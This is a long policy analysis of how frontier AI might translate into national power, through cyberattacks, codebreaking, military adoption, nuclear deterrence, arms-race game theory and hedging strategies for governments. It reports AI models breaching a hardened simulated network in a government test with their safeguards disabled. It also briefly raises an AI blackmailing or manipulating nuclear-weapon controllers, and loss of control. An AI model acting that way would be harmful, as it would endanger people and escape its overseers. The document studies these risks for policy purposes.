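
Better AI turns into usable power most directly through cyberattacks, because they need no factory. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported a test on Zero Energy, a simulated company network it had built to be hard to attack. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months on the network and predicted no model released in 2026 would break it.

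Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the simulation in all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, failed every time.

The network had separate corporate, management and research sections. The models started without login details and had to gain control of the research section by recovering a scrambled form of its administrator's password. AISI had not planted a route for them. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. At that price, 1,000 attempts would cost a government $168,000.

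The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, but a government with its own model could do the same. A more important difference for states is that the network had only automated protection, with nobody watching for intruders or responding to them, as a rival's military would. AISI had also turned off a Windows security feature, and the software lacked the latest updates.

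A setup error gave the models another advantage by letting them pose as machines inside the network, so they could reach protected systems without first breaking in. The result is therefore much stronger evidence about what these models can do inside a network than about whether they can get into one.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the test does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organization or evade a capable security team. But it noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

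Tests on real software and hardware show a similar pattern. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model had a 39% success rate on hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any challenge in the top category. The best-protected targets, which probably include those that matter most in a war, may still be out of reach.

A state can break into another country's networks without defeating it. Weisiger points out that Russia had every reason to use all its cyber weapons against Ukraine, yet cyberattacks have never disabled a whole society. Militaries can also keep critical systems off any outside network. But his evidence comes from human hackers, who are scarce and expensive. An AI that could attack thousands of networks at once for a few hundred dollars each might do more damage than any human team has.

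A cyber advantage may not last long. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that open-weight models were six to ten months behind the frontier in cyber abilities in 2025 and had since narrowed the gap. It warns, however, that they may not match the most recent jumps as quickly. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also wants organizations to fix software flaws within hours instead of days, which would give a state less time to exploit a flaw in a rival's network.

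### Codes that AI can weaken

On December 5, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so patching one product will not remove them. The companies told the US government and are withholding their methods. They say that the public faces no immediate threat and that the weaknesses do not affect the newer American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics to resist quantum computers.

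A working attack on widely used encryption would give a state power faster than almost anything else AI might discover. An intelligence agency could secretly read a rival's messages, starting with those it had collected years before. The National Security Agency (NSA) says adversaries are already storing encrypted data to decrypt later, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. Better encryption protects new messages but not the copies a rival already has.

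Defenders have to move more slowly. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to switch their systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. Armed forces own equipment that is much harder to change. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* explains that some devices have security functions built into their hardware, which may be impossible to update after purchase. Owners would then have to replace the devices.

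The new standards may also need changes. On November 30, Anthropic disclosed a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind two of them. Experts say the attack falls far short of breaking either standard, but it is one reason they want systems whose owners can replace the algorithms quickly.

It is hard to say how much power the December findings would have given a state that kept them secret, because the companies have not named the affected algorithms or said how practical an attack would be. American agencies see no "immediate and widespread threat". Two companies made such discoveries within a short time, so a third might well do the same, and any advantage from keeping them secret would be unlikely to last.

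The episode also shows how little control a government may have over a breakthrough. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the NSA had asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research. The companies appear to be continuing, and argue that a halt would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

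### Why armies change more slowly

Better AI could help an army plan, find targets and coordinate large numbers of drones. Weisiger accepts that these gains would be real but thinks people overestimate them. In war, each side tries to be unpredictable, so even a perfect strategist would lose some of the time. Germany's conquest of France in 1940 depended on a deception that could have ended with the attacking army surrounded. An AGI might have identified the best plan available, but that plan could still have failed.

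But small improvements in the odds can add up. If AI raised one side's chance of winning each battle from 50% to 60%, and the battles were independent, that side would have about a 98% chance of winning most of 101 battles. Weisiger's best answer is that battles are not independent, because the losing side learns. In Ukraine, both armies have responded to drones with jamming and simple nets. Anything that works well becomes the enemy's main target, and little equipment survives for long.

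An army that uses AI well would therefore need a constant supply of new drones and other machines, and its advantage would depend on how quickly factories could replace them. AI might eventually speed up production. Davidson estimated that after AGI, the world's stock of machines and buildings could double in about a year. At that rate, a country would have eight times its original capacity after three years, which would change a long war but have little effect on one that lasted six months.

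The organization also has to change. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues interviewed senior national security leaders for *AI and International Security* (2026), a paper from OpenAI, and the leaders often named adoption as the decisive factor. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, compared an armed force that cannot absorb AI to a guest at a feast: if "your jaw is wired shut, you can't eat". Commanders have to decide which choices to leave to AI, soldiers have to train with it, and engineers have to connect it to older equipment. Testing matters even more for armed forces than for businesses, because an enemy will search for situations in which the AI fails.

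Slow adoption can also leave a strong military exposed. Pruet and colleagues imagine that from 2030 AI makes research on undersea sensors ten times faster. By 2040 the field would have made a century of progress, before the last of twelve planned Columbia-class submarines had first deployed. The United States could not redesign the submarines in time. But a rival would still have to build the new sensors, place them across an ocean and learn to use them, so the research alone would not make the submarines easy to find.

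Weisiger expects the largest gap to open between armed forces that use AI and those that do not. An advanced military with slightly older AI would be at a smaller disadvantage, because many of the benefits of speed come well before AGI. Victory on the battlefield also may not bring political control. The United States failed to impose its preferred governments on Afghanistan and Iraq, but not for lack of military strength.

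### The months before a breakthrough spreads

In *How AI Innovation Becomes Geopolitical Power* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), RAND researchers expect private companies and universities to make most of the important discoveries, and rivals to get hold of them quickly. In their view, the United States has only the short period before that happens to build a lasting advantage. They want Washington to create a "conversion machine" of institutions that can anticipate breakthroughs, judge their importance and put new security capabilities into use before rivals do.

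The timing supports them, because American military certification alone can take longer than the US lead over China lasts. The country that develops a capability first can even be the second to field it. Suppose the United States needs 18 months to field a new capability, while China gets the idea four months later but needs only 12. China would have it in month 16, two months before the United States. This is Ding's argument about diffusion, applied to a much shorter timescale.

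Better institutions could shorten some of these delays, such as the time officials take to recognize a discovery or sign a contract, but they can do less about the time it takes to build a submarine. Governments also have to choose what to do with a discovery. If a government tells companies about a software flaw so they can fix it, it gives up the chance to use the flaw against a rival. If it keeps the flaw secret, its own hospitals and power grids stay vulnerable, and a rival's AI may find the same flaw within months.

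### Where conversion is fast, slow or unknown

Whether better AI turns into national power depends on how much work remains after the AI has succeeded.

| Field | What remains to be done | Likely speed |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Get into the network and avoid its defenders | Fast, within days or weeks, but the advantage may last only months |
| Codebreaking | Turn a mathematical weakness into a practical attack | Fast if an attack is practical, which outsiders cannot yet judge |
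| Replacing weak cryptography | Update software and replace some hardware | Months for a prepared company, years for much military equipment |
| Conventional forces | Build, test and supply equipment, and retrain people | Slow, usually years |
| Productivity | Reorganize firms and train workers | Slow so far |
| Explosive growth | Automate physical work and keep rivals from copying it | Unknown |
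| Influence over information | Win users and keep their trust | Unknown |

The third condition for a turning point therefore comes closest to being met in espionage and cyberattack. A state with a lead of a few months could use it to steal secrets or disrupt a rival's economy. To force a major power to submit, the state would need either a lead that lasted through years of building and training, or hackers who could disable the forces its army could not yet defeat.

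## Do nuclear weapons limit the advantage, and can fear alone cause a war?

A state that used AI to outproduce and outfight its rival still could not dictate terms if the rival could destroy its cities with nuclear weapons. Nine countries have these weapons, including the United States and China. The fourth condition for a turning point is therefore that AI takes away a rival's second-strike capability, which is its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack.

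### Why a small arsenal can offset a large lead

The political scientist James Fearon makes the main case against this in the Perry World House and RAND collection. He starts from the strategist Thomas Schelling's observation that nuclear weapons let a country destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. Before 1945, a country's safety depended on the size of its forces, and therefore on its population, economy and allies. Fearon thinks this is no longer true for a country with a minimally adequate nuclear force.

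North Korea has a tiny economy and less than half of South Korea's population, or 2% of China's, yet its nuclear weapons make an invasion too dangerous to try. The United States has thousands more warheads and has still failed to make North Korea give up its weapons program. Even if AI multiplied American economic output by ten, an invasion would be no safer.

Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, in which size and strength matter most. A serious conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, where each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome. Kim Jong Un would probably risk more to stay in power than any American president would to remove him, and he could still raise the risk of nuclear war when facing an army of AI-guided drones.

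### What a disarming strike would have to achieve

To escape nuclear retaliation, an attacker would have to destroy nearly all of the enemy's nuclear weapons before they could be used, or intercept nearly all of them after launch. Destroying them before use would require finding and hitting submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stocks at about the same time, and thousands of sensors, weapons and people would all have to perform as planned.

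Even a very successful strike can leave some weapons intact. Suppose the defender has 200 weapons and the strike destroys each one with 99% probability, independently of the others. On average two survive, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%.

| Chance of destroying each weapon | Average survivors out of 200 | Chance that at least one of 200 survives | Chance that at least one of 400 survives |
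|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 99% | 2 | 87% | 98% |
| 99.9% | 0.2 | 18% | 33% |
| 99.99% | 0.02 | 2% | 4% |

To be 99% sure of destroying all 200 weapons, the attacker could miss only about one weapon in 20,000. If missile defenses stopped 90% of the surviving weapons, a strike with a 99% chance of destroying each weapon would work as well as one with a 99.9% chance and no defenses, but the attacker would still have an 18% chance of losing at least one city.

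Real failures would be correlated. One missed submarine carries many warheads, and one wrong assumption about the enemy's command network could leave most of the arsenal usable. One hidden flaw could also disable the whole arsenal at once. Either way, the safety of the attacker's cities would depend on a few assumptions about the enemy.

Fearon next argues that an attacker could not test those assumptions. An air traffic system becomes reliable because it runs every day and its operators learn from mistakes, but a disarming strike happens only once. AI could simulate the strike, but the simulation would depend on guesses about how equipment and people would perform in a nuclear war, which the attacker has never seen. If the AI estimated a 99.9% chance of success, leaders would have no good way to check that figure.

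The defender would also respond, perhaps by adding decoys, moving its weapons unpredictably and cutting its command systems off from outside networks. If better sensors made the oceans transparent, submarines could move to Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai, where enemy submarine hunters could not follow. An attack on communications alone would probably have only a temporary effect, so the attacker would also have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before communications returned. Edward Geist of RAND argues that AI may help the side that is hiding. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes his idea that AI could act as a "fog of war machine", making military deception more effective.

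Perfect missile defense faces the same difficulties. Nobody can test a national system against a full-scale attack, and the other side can overwhelm it with decoys and missiles that change course in flight. The other side can also stop relying on missiles. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defenses.

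Fearon concedes that he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people who control nuclear weapons. He objects that if superintelligence can do anything the laws of physics allow, there are infinitely many threats and no sensible way to plan for them. This is a fair criticism of how people argue, but it doesn't show that all such abilities are unattainable.

### How AI could still weaken deterrence

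In *Foreign Affairs* in 2025, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace examined whether AI might end mutual assured destruction, and they discussed the question that November with Luisa Rodriguez for 80,000 Hours. They assess three ways it might do so: finding a rival's launchers, disabling its command networks and improving missile defenses. They add that even if deterrence survives, AI could make nuclear weapons more dangerous by encouraging arms races and riskier postures and by leaving leaders very little time to respond.

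Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that the danger comes from a large lead in AI. A country with roughly equal AI can look for weaknesses in its own forces and fix them, but one with much worse AI might not learn that a rival could track its submarines until it was too late to build an alternative. This is a useful correction to Fearon, whose defender always seems to know about a threat in time to counter it.

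But the attacker also needs time to build hardware. A lead of four to nine months is too short to build a new network of undersea sensors unless AI makes factories far faster, and the defender might notice the work.

Command networks are the more worrying route because attacking them may require little new hardware. Fearon's argument is also weakest here. He says only that he would be surprised if there were no clever way to secure the links, and suggests combining strong encryption with printed tables of random codes. The weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in December 2026 are a reason to distrust some encryption. Random codes held only by the sender and receiver do not depend on the same mathematics, so this part of his suggestion still looks sound. But a government would have to adopt such measures before a crisis and test them against AI at least as good as its rival's.

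Improving the odds of a successful first strike can do harm even if no one launches one. Suppose AI raises the chance of destroying each of a defender's 200 weapons from 90% to 99%. The attacker would still probably lose a city, but the number of weapons expected to survive would fall from 20 to two. The defender might respond by building more weapons or preparing to launch at the first warning of an attack. Fearon thinks a planned first strike would remain unlikely, and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to attack.

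AI in the warning system could make such a crisis worse. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warns of automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's analysis over their own judgment. A president with ten minutes to decide has little chance to find out why a system that reports high confidence is wrong.

On this evidence, the fourth condition is the least likely to hold. It would take a large lead, a weakness the defender had missed, and leaders willing to risk their own cities on an untried plan.

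### What nuclear weapons do not deter

A secure arsenal protects a country's survival much better than its other interests. Kritik Bakış's *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* lists recent attacks that nuclear weapons failed to prevent. Ukraine has hit targets deep inside Russia, including some connected to its nuclear forces. Iran has fired missiles and drones at cities in Israel, which is widely believed to have nuclear weapons. In May 2025 India and Pakistan struck far across each other's borders. Fearon's argument covers attempts to conquer a nuclear power, and none of these attackers was attempting that.

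The leader in AI could therefore gain a good deal without disarming anyone. It could keep each cyberattack too small or too ambiguous to justify a nuclear reply. It might also win a local war. Fearon expects that the first countries to use AI well on the battlefield will be able to take or hold territory that matters less to a nuclear rival than its own survival. He gives the example of Azerbaijan, whose early use of drones helped it conquer Nagorno-Karabakh.

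Taiwan is the most serious case. Fearon thinks AI-assisted targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack, but he expects AI to favor defenders in general, because attackers have to cross open ground. Better hacking might discourage both sides, since neither could be sure its own systems would work when needed.

Most countries have no nuclear weapons. An AI leader could put much more pressure on them, unless a nuclear ally were willing to take risks on their behalf. So even if nuclear deterrence between Washington and Beijing holds, AI could change which of them has more influence in Southeast Asia or the Gulf.

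### What the atomic monopoly bought

The United States was once the only country with a decisive weapon, the atomic bomb. Its monopoly lasted from the summer of 1945 until August 29, 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own. Those four years are far longer than any recent estimate of the American lead in AI.

The American nuclear monopoly did not let the United States dictate to the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union rejected the 1946 Baruch Plan, in which the United States proposed to put atomic energy under international control and eventually give up its own bombs. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and that June the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin. The United States sent bombers to Britain as a signal, but it broke the blockade by flying in food and coal for almost a year.

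America's early nuclear lead was smaller in practice than it looked. The United States had only about 50 bombs in mid-1948, and the Soviet army could have threatened much of Western Europe in reply. American leaders also did not want to start a preventive war against a recent ally. The bomb may still have discouraged a Soviet attack while Western Europe recovered and NATO formed, but it is hard to prove why a war did not happen.

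American officials also misjudged how long their nuclear monopoly would last. In July 1949 the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most likely have its first bomb in mid-1953, but the Soviets tested one in August 1949. Spies inside the Manhattan Project had helped them catch up.

This history counts against Aschenbrenner's proposal to win the AI race first and then offer the loser a deal. The Soviet Union turned down such an offer when it was plainly behind, because it expected to catch up. A defender of the plan could reply that a superintelligence would do much more than 50 bombs, and would let the leader stop its rivals from catching up. But the leader would still have to be willing to use that power. Weisiger points out that nuclear powers have often struggled in conflicts with countries without nuclear weapons, and doubts that even a new nuclear monopoly would settle everyday disputes.

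### Why belief can matter more than fact

Even if Fearon is right, a war could still start, because leaders act on what they believe. Karl Mueller of RAND, writing in the same collection, distinguishes strategic reality from perception in this way. If Chinese leaders came to think that an American AI would soon neutralize their missiles, they might attack to prevent it, even if the AI could not do so.

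Such an attack would be preventive, meaning that a state fights now because it expects to be in a worse position later. Mueller's example is Japan in 1941, whose leaders started a disastrous war because they thought the alternative was worse. Threats do little to stop a government that already expects to suffer if it does nothing.

Suppose a government thinks a rival's breakthrough would do it 100 units of harm, and that an attack has a 50% chance of preventing the breakthrough. If retaliation would do 30 units of harm, attacking looks worthwhile once the government puts the chance of a breakthrough above 60% (0.6 × 0.5 × 100 = 30). The government may therefore attack even if the true chance is only 5%, as long as it doesn't know that.

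If nuclear retaliation would inflict a loss of 1,000 on the attacker, attacking is a mistake even when the breakthrough is certain. But if quiet sabotage would bring a loss of only 2, because the victim might never learn who did it, it looks worthwhile whenever the probability of a breakthrough is above 4%. Mueller therefore expects great-power wars to remain the easiest to deter and small, deniable attacks the hardest. MAIM, the proposal to deter AI projects by threatening sabotage, relies on small, deniable attacks of this kind. A victim might respond with a larger attack, and a series of small attacks could end in a war that neither side would have chosen at the start.

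Mueller does not predict such a war. Hostile governments are common, but wars between them are rare, partly because leaders dislike taking risks they can see. China may also be content to let the United States reach AGI first and then copy it, in which case sabotage would destroy what it hopes to steal.

He sorts the ways to prevent an attack into three groups. A state can make an attack likely to fail, by protecting its data centers and having spares. It can threaten to retaliate, which works poorly if it can't identify the attacker. Or it can make peace more attractive, for instance by sharing some of the benefits of AI. Some measures, such as getting better at tracing cyberattacks, help without alarming anyone. AGI Rideout, the strategy he developed with Frelinger, favors resilience for a similar reason.

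### The missile gap

In the late 1950s, the United States accelerated its missile program in response to a frightening forecast that turned out to be wrong. The US Air Force predicted that the Soviet Union would have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1960, several hundred more than the United States planned to deploy, according to a Foreign Policy article that Minval, an Azerbaijani news site, republished in Russian. The Air Force based its forecast on how many missiles Soviet factories could produce.

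Soviet leaders encouraged the mistake. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, Nikita Khrushchev boasted about his missiles, and John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in the 1960 presidential campaign. By September 1961, with the help of satellite photographs, American intelligence had cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers, which meant that the gap was in the United States' favor.

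By then the United States had committed to a large force, which grew to include 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Historians often give the Soviet Union's nuclear inferiority as one of Khrushchev's reasons for putting missiles in Cuba in 1962. The false estimate did not lead to a preventive war, but the buildup it encouraged probably contributed to the most dangerous crisis of the Cold War.

Analysts could easily make the same kind of error with AI. They can count China's chips and power plants to estimate what it could build, as the Air Force did with Soviet factories, but they can't tell from those counts what it is building.

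In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, Ferguson (2026) also compares the AI race with the late 1950s. He wants the two governments to move quickly to a détente based on AI arms control. In the nuclear case, Washington and Moscow set up a hotline only after the Cuban crisis had frightened them both.

### Is ambiguity or speed the greater danger?

Sarah Kreps would read the missile gap as a warning about ambiguity. She notes that from 1945 to 1962 the superpowers knew little about each other and went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. A rival's progress in AI is even harder to observe because there are no missiles to photograph. Her argument for getting through the period before AGI quickly depends on moderate transparency, with published test results and visible signs of how much computing power each developer uses. It also depends on AGI itself reducing misunderstanding.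 She imagines governments and companies running separate simulations with shared methods, so that leaders could see how a blockade or a sanction might look to the other side.

Miles Brundage thinks speed makes such crises likely. Mutual assured destruction took years of diplomacy and talks between the two militaries to become stable. With AI, the balance might change within weeks. A state that believed a rival was about to neutralize its deterrent would have to decide how to respond before it could check whether the threat was real. He also fears a "flash war", in which automated systems on both sides escalate before people understand what is happening, much as trading programs did in the stock market crash of May 2010.

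Both would welcome more transparency, but they disagree about whether a fast race would produce it. Brundage has the better evidence so far. As progress sped up in 2026, Anthropic kept most of METR's best evidence secret because it might help competitors. Companies under competitive pressure have a reason to hide the information a foreign government would most like to have.

Faster progress also makes what governments learn go out of date sooner. If AI's time horizon doubles every seven months, an intelligence estimate that takes a year to prepare is too low by a factor of about 3.3 when it reaches the president, or by a factor of ten if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

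Kreps is right that slowing down would not by itself make anyone less suspicious. A long secret race could be as bad as a short one. Brundage's remedy would also reduce the ambiguity. He wants common safety and security standards, with inspectors who check compliance partly by accounting for how developers use large stocks of chips. He thinks governments need to start early because past agreements of this kind took years to negotiate.

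### When racing is the rational choice

Two governments can end up in a dangerous race without misunderstanding each other. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the United States and China as players in a series of games. The first is a prisoner's dilemma in which each country chooses once. Both economies would grow fastest if the countries cooperated, but each country does better by sabotaging the other whatever its rival does, so both choose sabotage.

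*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* uses simple numbers to describe a nuclear arms race. Building weapons costs 1, and a country that has them alone can take 2 from its rival. If neither builds, each gets 0. If only one builds, it gains 1 and its rival loses 2. If both build, each loses 1. Whatever its rival does, a country does better by 1 if it builds, so both build and end up worse off than if neither had.

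Root then adds "wonder weapons", repeated play and the possibility of a preemptive strike, and finds that each strengthens the incentive to compete. The result for repeated play is surprising, because repetition often helps cooperation by letting countries punish cheating in later rounds. In the nuclear example, a country that cheats gains 1 now and loses 1 in every later round, so one round of punishment cancels the gain. If a wonder weapon raises the prize from 2 to 10, cheating gains 9, and the punishment takes nine rounds to cancel it. A winner that could disarm its rival might not face any later rounds. The possibility of a preemptive strike also gives each country a reason to move first.

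Only Root's final model gives much reason for hope. It adds dangers that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse, loss of control and the spread of AI to others. These could make it rational for both to cooperate to stop that spread. The table extends the nuclear example with an invented shared danger that lowers each country's payoff by 3 if either races.

| Situation | Both hold back | You race alone | Rival races alone | Both race | Stable outcome |
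|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prize of 2 | 0 | 1 | −2 | −1 | Both race |
| Prize of 10 | 0 | 9 | −10 | −1 | Both race |
| Prize of 2, shared danger of 3 | 0 | −2 | −5 | −4 | Both hold back, or both race |
| Prize of 10, shared danger of 3 | 0 | 6 | −13 | −4 | Both race |

In the third row, a country that trusts its rival to hold back should do the same, because 0 is better than −2. If it expects the rival to race, it should race too, because −4 is better than −5. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) reaches a similar result in a separate model, where each country chooses between a normal pace and a faster one that neglects safety. If being first is worth more than the perceived risks, countries tend to accelerate. If the perceived risks are greater, they may still accelerate, but an agreement to slow down becomes more stable.

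Which outcome they get depends on what each government believes about the other. With the numbers in the third row, a government should race only if it thinks the chance that its rival is racing is more than two-thirds. An exaggerated intelligence estimate could lead it to race, and a rival that saw this would have good reason to race too. An inspection that lowered the estimate to 50% would make holding back the better choice.

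The size of the prize also matters. With a prize of 10, the harm from the shared danger would have to exceed 9 before either country had a reason to hold back. Fearon's argument implies that the prize is much smaller than people fear, at least against a country with a secure nuclear force. But this helps only if both governments believe it. Mueller therefore advises the leader in AI to avoid overselling the military power of AGI while its rival feels insecure. He admits that Washington has fairly little influence over this message, because AI companies have strong reasons to tell investors that AGI will be very powerful.

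## How to choose between a hedge and a pivot, and what governments have chosen

A government can choose a strategy without knowing whether AI is a turning point. It needs a rough idea of how likely that is, and of how serious the downsides of each strategy would be in either case.

### A choice with invented numbers

The losses in this table are invented, and only their relative sizes matter. Carrying on means keeping the existing strategy and treating AI as one technology among many.

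| Strategy | Loss if there is a turning point | Loss if there is none | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 100 | 0 | 90 |
| Hedge | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| Pivot | 10 | 50 | 50 |

If p is the probability of a turning point, the expected loss is 100p from carrying on, 10 + 30p from hedging and 50 − 40p from pivoting. Hedging beats carrying on when p is above 1/7, or about 14%, and pivoting beats hedging when p is above 4/7, or about 57%. At 30%, for example, the expected losses are 30 from carrying on, 19 from hedging and 38 from pivoting.

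Someone should therefore hedge whether they put the chance at 20% or 50%. The two illustrative estimates of the chance that all four conditions hold are 13%, if the conditions are independent, and 44%, if a break from trend makes the others more likely. The first is just below the hedging threshold, and the second is well within the hedging range.

A government that doesn't trust any estimate of p can instead compare each strategy's regret, which is the difference between its loss and the smallest loss possible in the same world. Carrying on could leave the government 90 worse off than the best choice, pivoting 50, and hedging only 30.

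The table assumes that a pivot works. Suppose instead that it provokes China into racing or sabotage, raising the loss from pivoting in the turning-point world from 10 to 30. The expected loss from pivoting becomes 50 − 20p, and pivoting beats hedging only if p is above 80%. Changing this one assumption moves the threshold from 57% to 80%, a larger change than most new evidence about AI would justify in p.

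### Warning time and the speed of a pivot

A government that hedges hopes to pivot later if it has to. Suppose that in the turning-point world it loses 20 if it gets a warning and finishes its pivot in time, and 60 otherwise. The loss of 40 in the first table is the average of the two, which is the expected loss if both outcomes are equally likely.

The chance that a pivot finishes in time depends on how much warning there is and how long the pivot takes. If the warning is equally likely to be any length from zero to 24 months, a pivot that takes 18 months has a 25% chance of finishing in time.

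| Time a later pivot takes | Chance of finishing in time | Hedging beats carrying on above | Pivoting now beats hedging above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 25% | 17% | 50% |
| 12 months | 50% | 14% | 57% |
| 6 months | 75% | 12.5% | 67% |

A faster pivot makes hedging the best choice over a wider range of probabilities, so some of the most useful spending in a hedge is on making a later pivot faster. Before building or signing anything, a government could approve sites for power plants, design a secure data center and work out with its rivals how inspections would operate.

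Faster AI progress weakens the case for hedging. If the longest possible warning shrinks from 24 months to 12, a 12-month pivot begun at the warning never finishes in time, and pivoting now beats hedging at any probability above 44%. Sprinters, who expect little or no warning, can therefore reasonably want to pivot at odds that would not persuade anyone else. But an 18-month program that starts today still fails if the turning point is six months away.

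Reversibility matters as much as speed. If a government could limit its loss without a turning point to 25 by abandoning its pivot halfway, pivoting would beat hedging once the probability of a turning point exceeded 33%, instead of 57%. Building power plants is fairly reversible because factories and homes can use the electricity. Cancelling a submarine program is harder to reverse, as is a rival's decision to start racing.

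### Where such tables mislead

Anyone can get the answer they want from such a table by choosing the losses. If the loss from carrying on in the turning-point world is 1,000 instead of 100, hedging is worthwhile at any probability above about 1%. An advocate who describes a bad enough catastrophe can justify almost any expense, so large losses need more scrutiny than the rest. Minimizing the maximum regret doesn't solve the problem, because it ignores probability. At p = 1%, carrying on has an expected loss of 1 and hedging has an expected loss of 10.3, but hedging still has the smallest maximum regret.

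The table also puts money, lost wars and loss of control over AI on a single scale, and it includes only two possible worlds. A country might keep its nuclear deterrent but lose a war over Taiwan, and that outcome isn't clearly in either column.

A more serious problem is that p may depend on what the government does. Suppose the chance of a turning point is 40% if the United States hedges but 60% if it pivots, because China then starts to race and both countries move faster. After pivoting, American officials would conclude from the 60% that they had been right, since at that probability the expected loss is 26 from pivoting and 28 from hedging. But hedging would have kept the chance at 40%, with an expected loss of only 22.

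The table is more useful for identifying what people disagree about. For example, two officials who fill it in separately may find that they agree about AI but disagree about China.

### Choosing triggers in advance

A government that hedges needs triggers for pivoting, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) is a useful guide to what they might be. It summarizes a September 2025 meeting at the US Capitol of about 80 people from government, industry and research. The federation held the meeting with the Future of Life Institute, which also funded the work.

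The participants thought academic benchmarks were a poor guide to strategic risk, and wanted officials to define advanced AI by what it can do and pair each definition with observable signposts. The federation suggests watching for three abilities: automating a large part of research and development, working alone over long periods, and contributing meaningfully to military or strategic decisions. It leaves the exact thresholds to government agencies. The table below uses illustrative thresholds to show how a government might turn each ability into a trigger.

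| Ability | Possible trigger | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Automating research | Two laboratories improve their models at four times the pace of 2024 and 2025, without faster growth in computing power | Send government testers into the laboratories and start the slowest construction projects |
| Working alone for long periods | A model reliably completes month-long projects in an organization it has never seen | Rehearse emergency plans and test whether operators can shut the model down |
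| Affecting military outcomes | A model breaks into a realistic, staffed copy of a nuclear command network | Isolate the weak links, switch to backups and open talks with rivals about theirs |

None of these responses is a full pivot. Participants at the meeting expected such abilities to emerge unevenly and piecemeal, so a government would probably do better to take several small steps than to change everything in response to a single warning.

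The rate of false alarms also affects whether a government should pivot when its trigger goes off. Suppose a government puts the chance of a turning point at 20%, and its trigger would go off in 80% of worlds with a turning point and 10% of worlds without one. Out of 100 worlds, it would go off in 16 of the 20 with a turning point and 8 of the 80 without one. When it goes off, the chance of a turning point is 16 out of 24, or 67%, which is enough to justify a pivot in the first table. If it went off in 30% of worlds without a turning point, the chance would be only 40%, and the government should keep hedging.

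The government also learns something if the better trigger hasn't gone off by the date when it should have. The chance of a turning point then falls to about 5%, and the government could stop paying for most of the hedge. But this reasoning holds only if nobody is hiding the evidence. Most of the relevant evidence is inside private companies, and Anthropic has already shown that a company can withhold it from the public for commercial reasons.

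The federation therefore suggests secure channels through which companies could report incidents and worrying behavior without fear of punishment. It also suggests that the government learn to test models itself and set up a coordination center, modeled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center, to combine intelligence with response plans. These steps are sensible because a trigger is of little use if the people who see it go off work in a different agency from the people who have to respond.

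### What officials chose under pressure

RAND's Day After AGI exercises are some of the best available evidence on how officials might choose without triggers. According to Girven, the team ran 52 two-hour sessions across nine scenarios in a year. The scenarios cover very different crises. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten sessions with 119 participants who faced a pandemic after the accidental release of an AI-generated virus.

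The scenario closest to the choice between a hedge and a pivot is Two Moonshots, which RAND ran six times. Participants first heard from American intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party had approved a $200 billion program to reach AGI within 12 months. They then learned that a leading American company claimed to have reached AGI and wanted direct government support.

Predd and colleagues found that recommendations depended largely on participants' views on how much time was left and whether the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Participants who believed in such an advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would require the government to bypass its normal procedures. They were also more willing to consider measures that might help American AI but make a crisis with China less stable. Participants who worried most about safety were ready to give up some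 of the American lead in return for an understanding with Beijing.

The thresholds in the loss tables depend on these same judgments, which the participants had to make in two hours. They also had to decide whether to believe a company that was asking for money. They said they wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether AGI would bring a durable advantage, which suggests they didn't think the government could do this yet.

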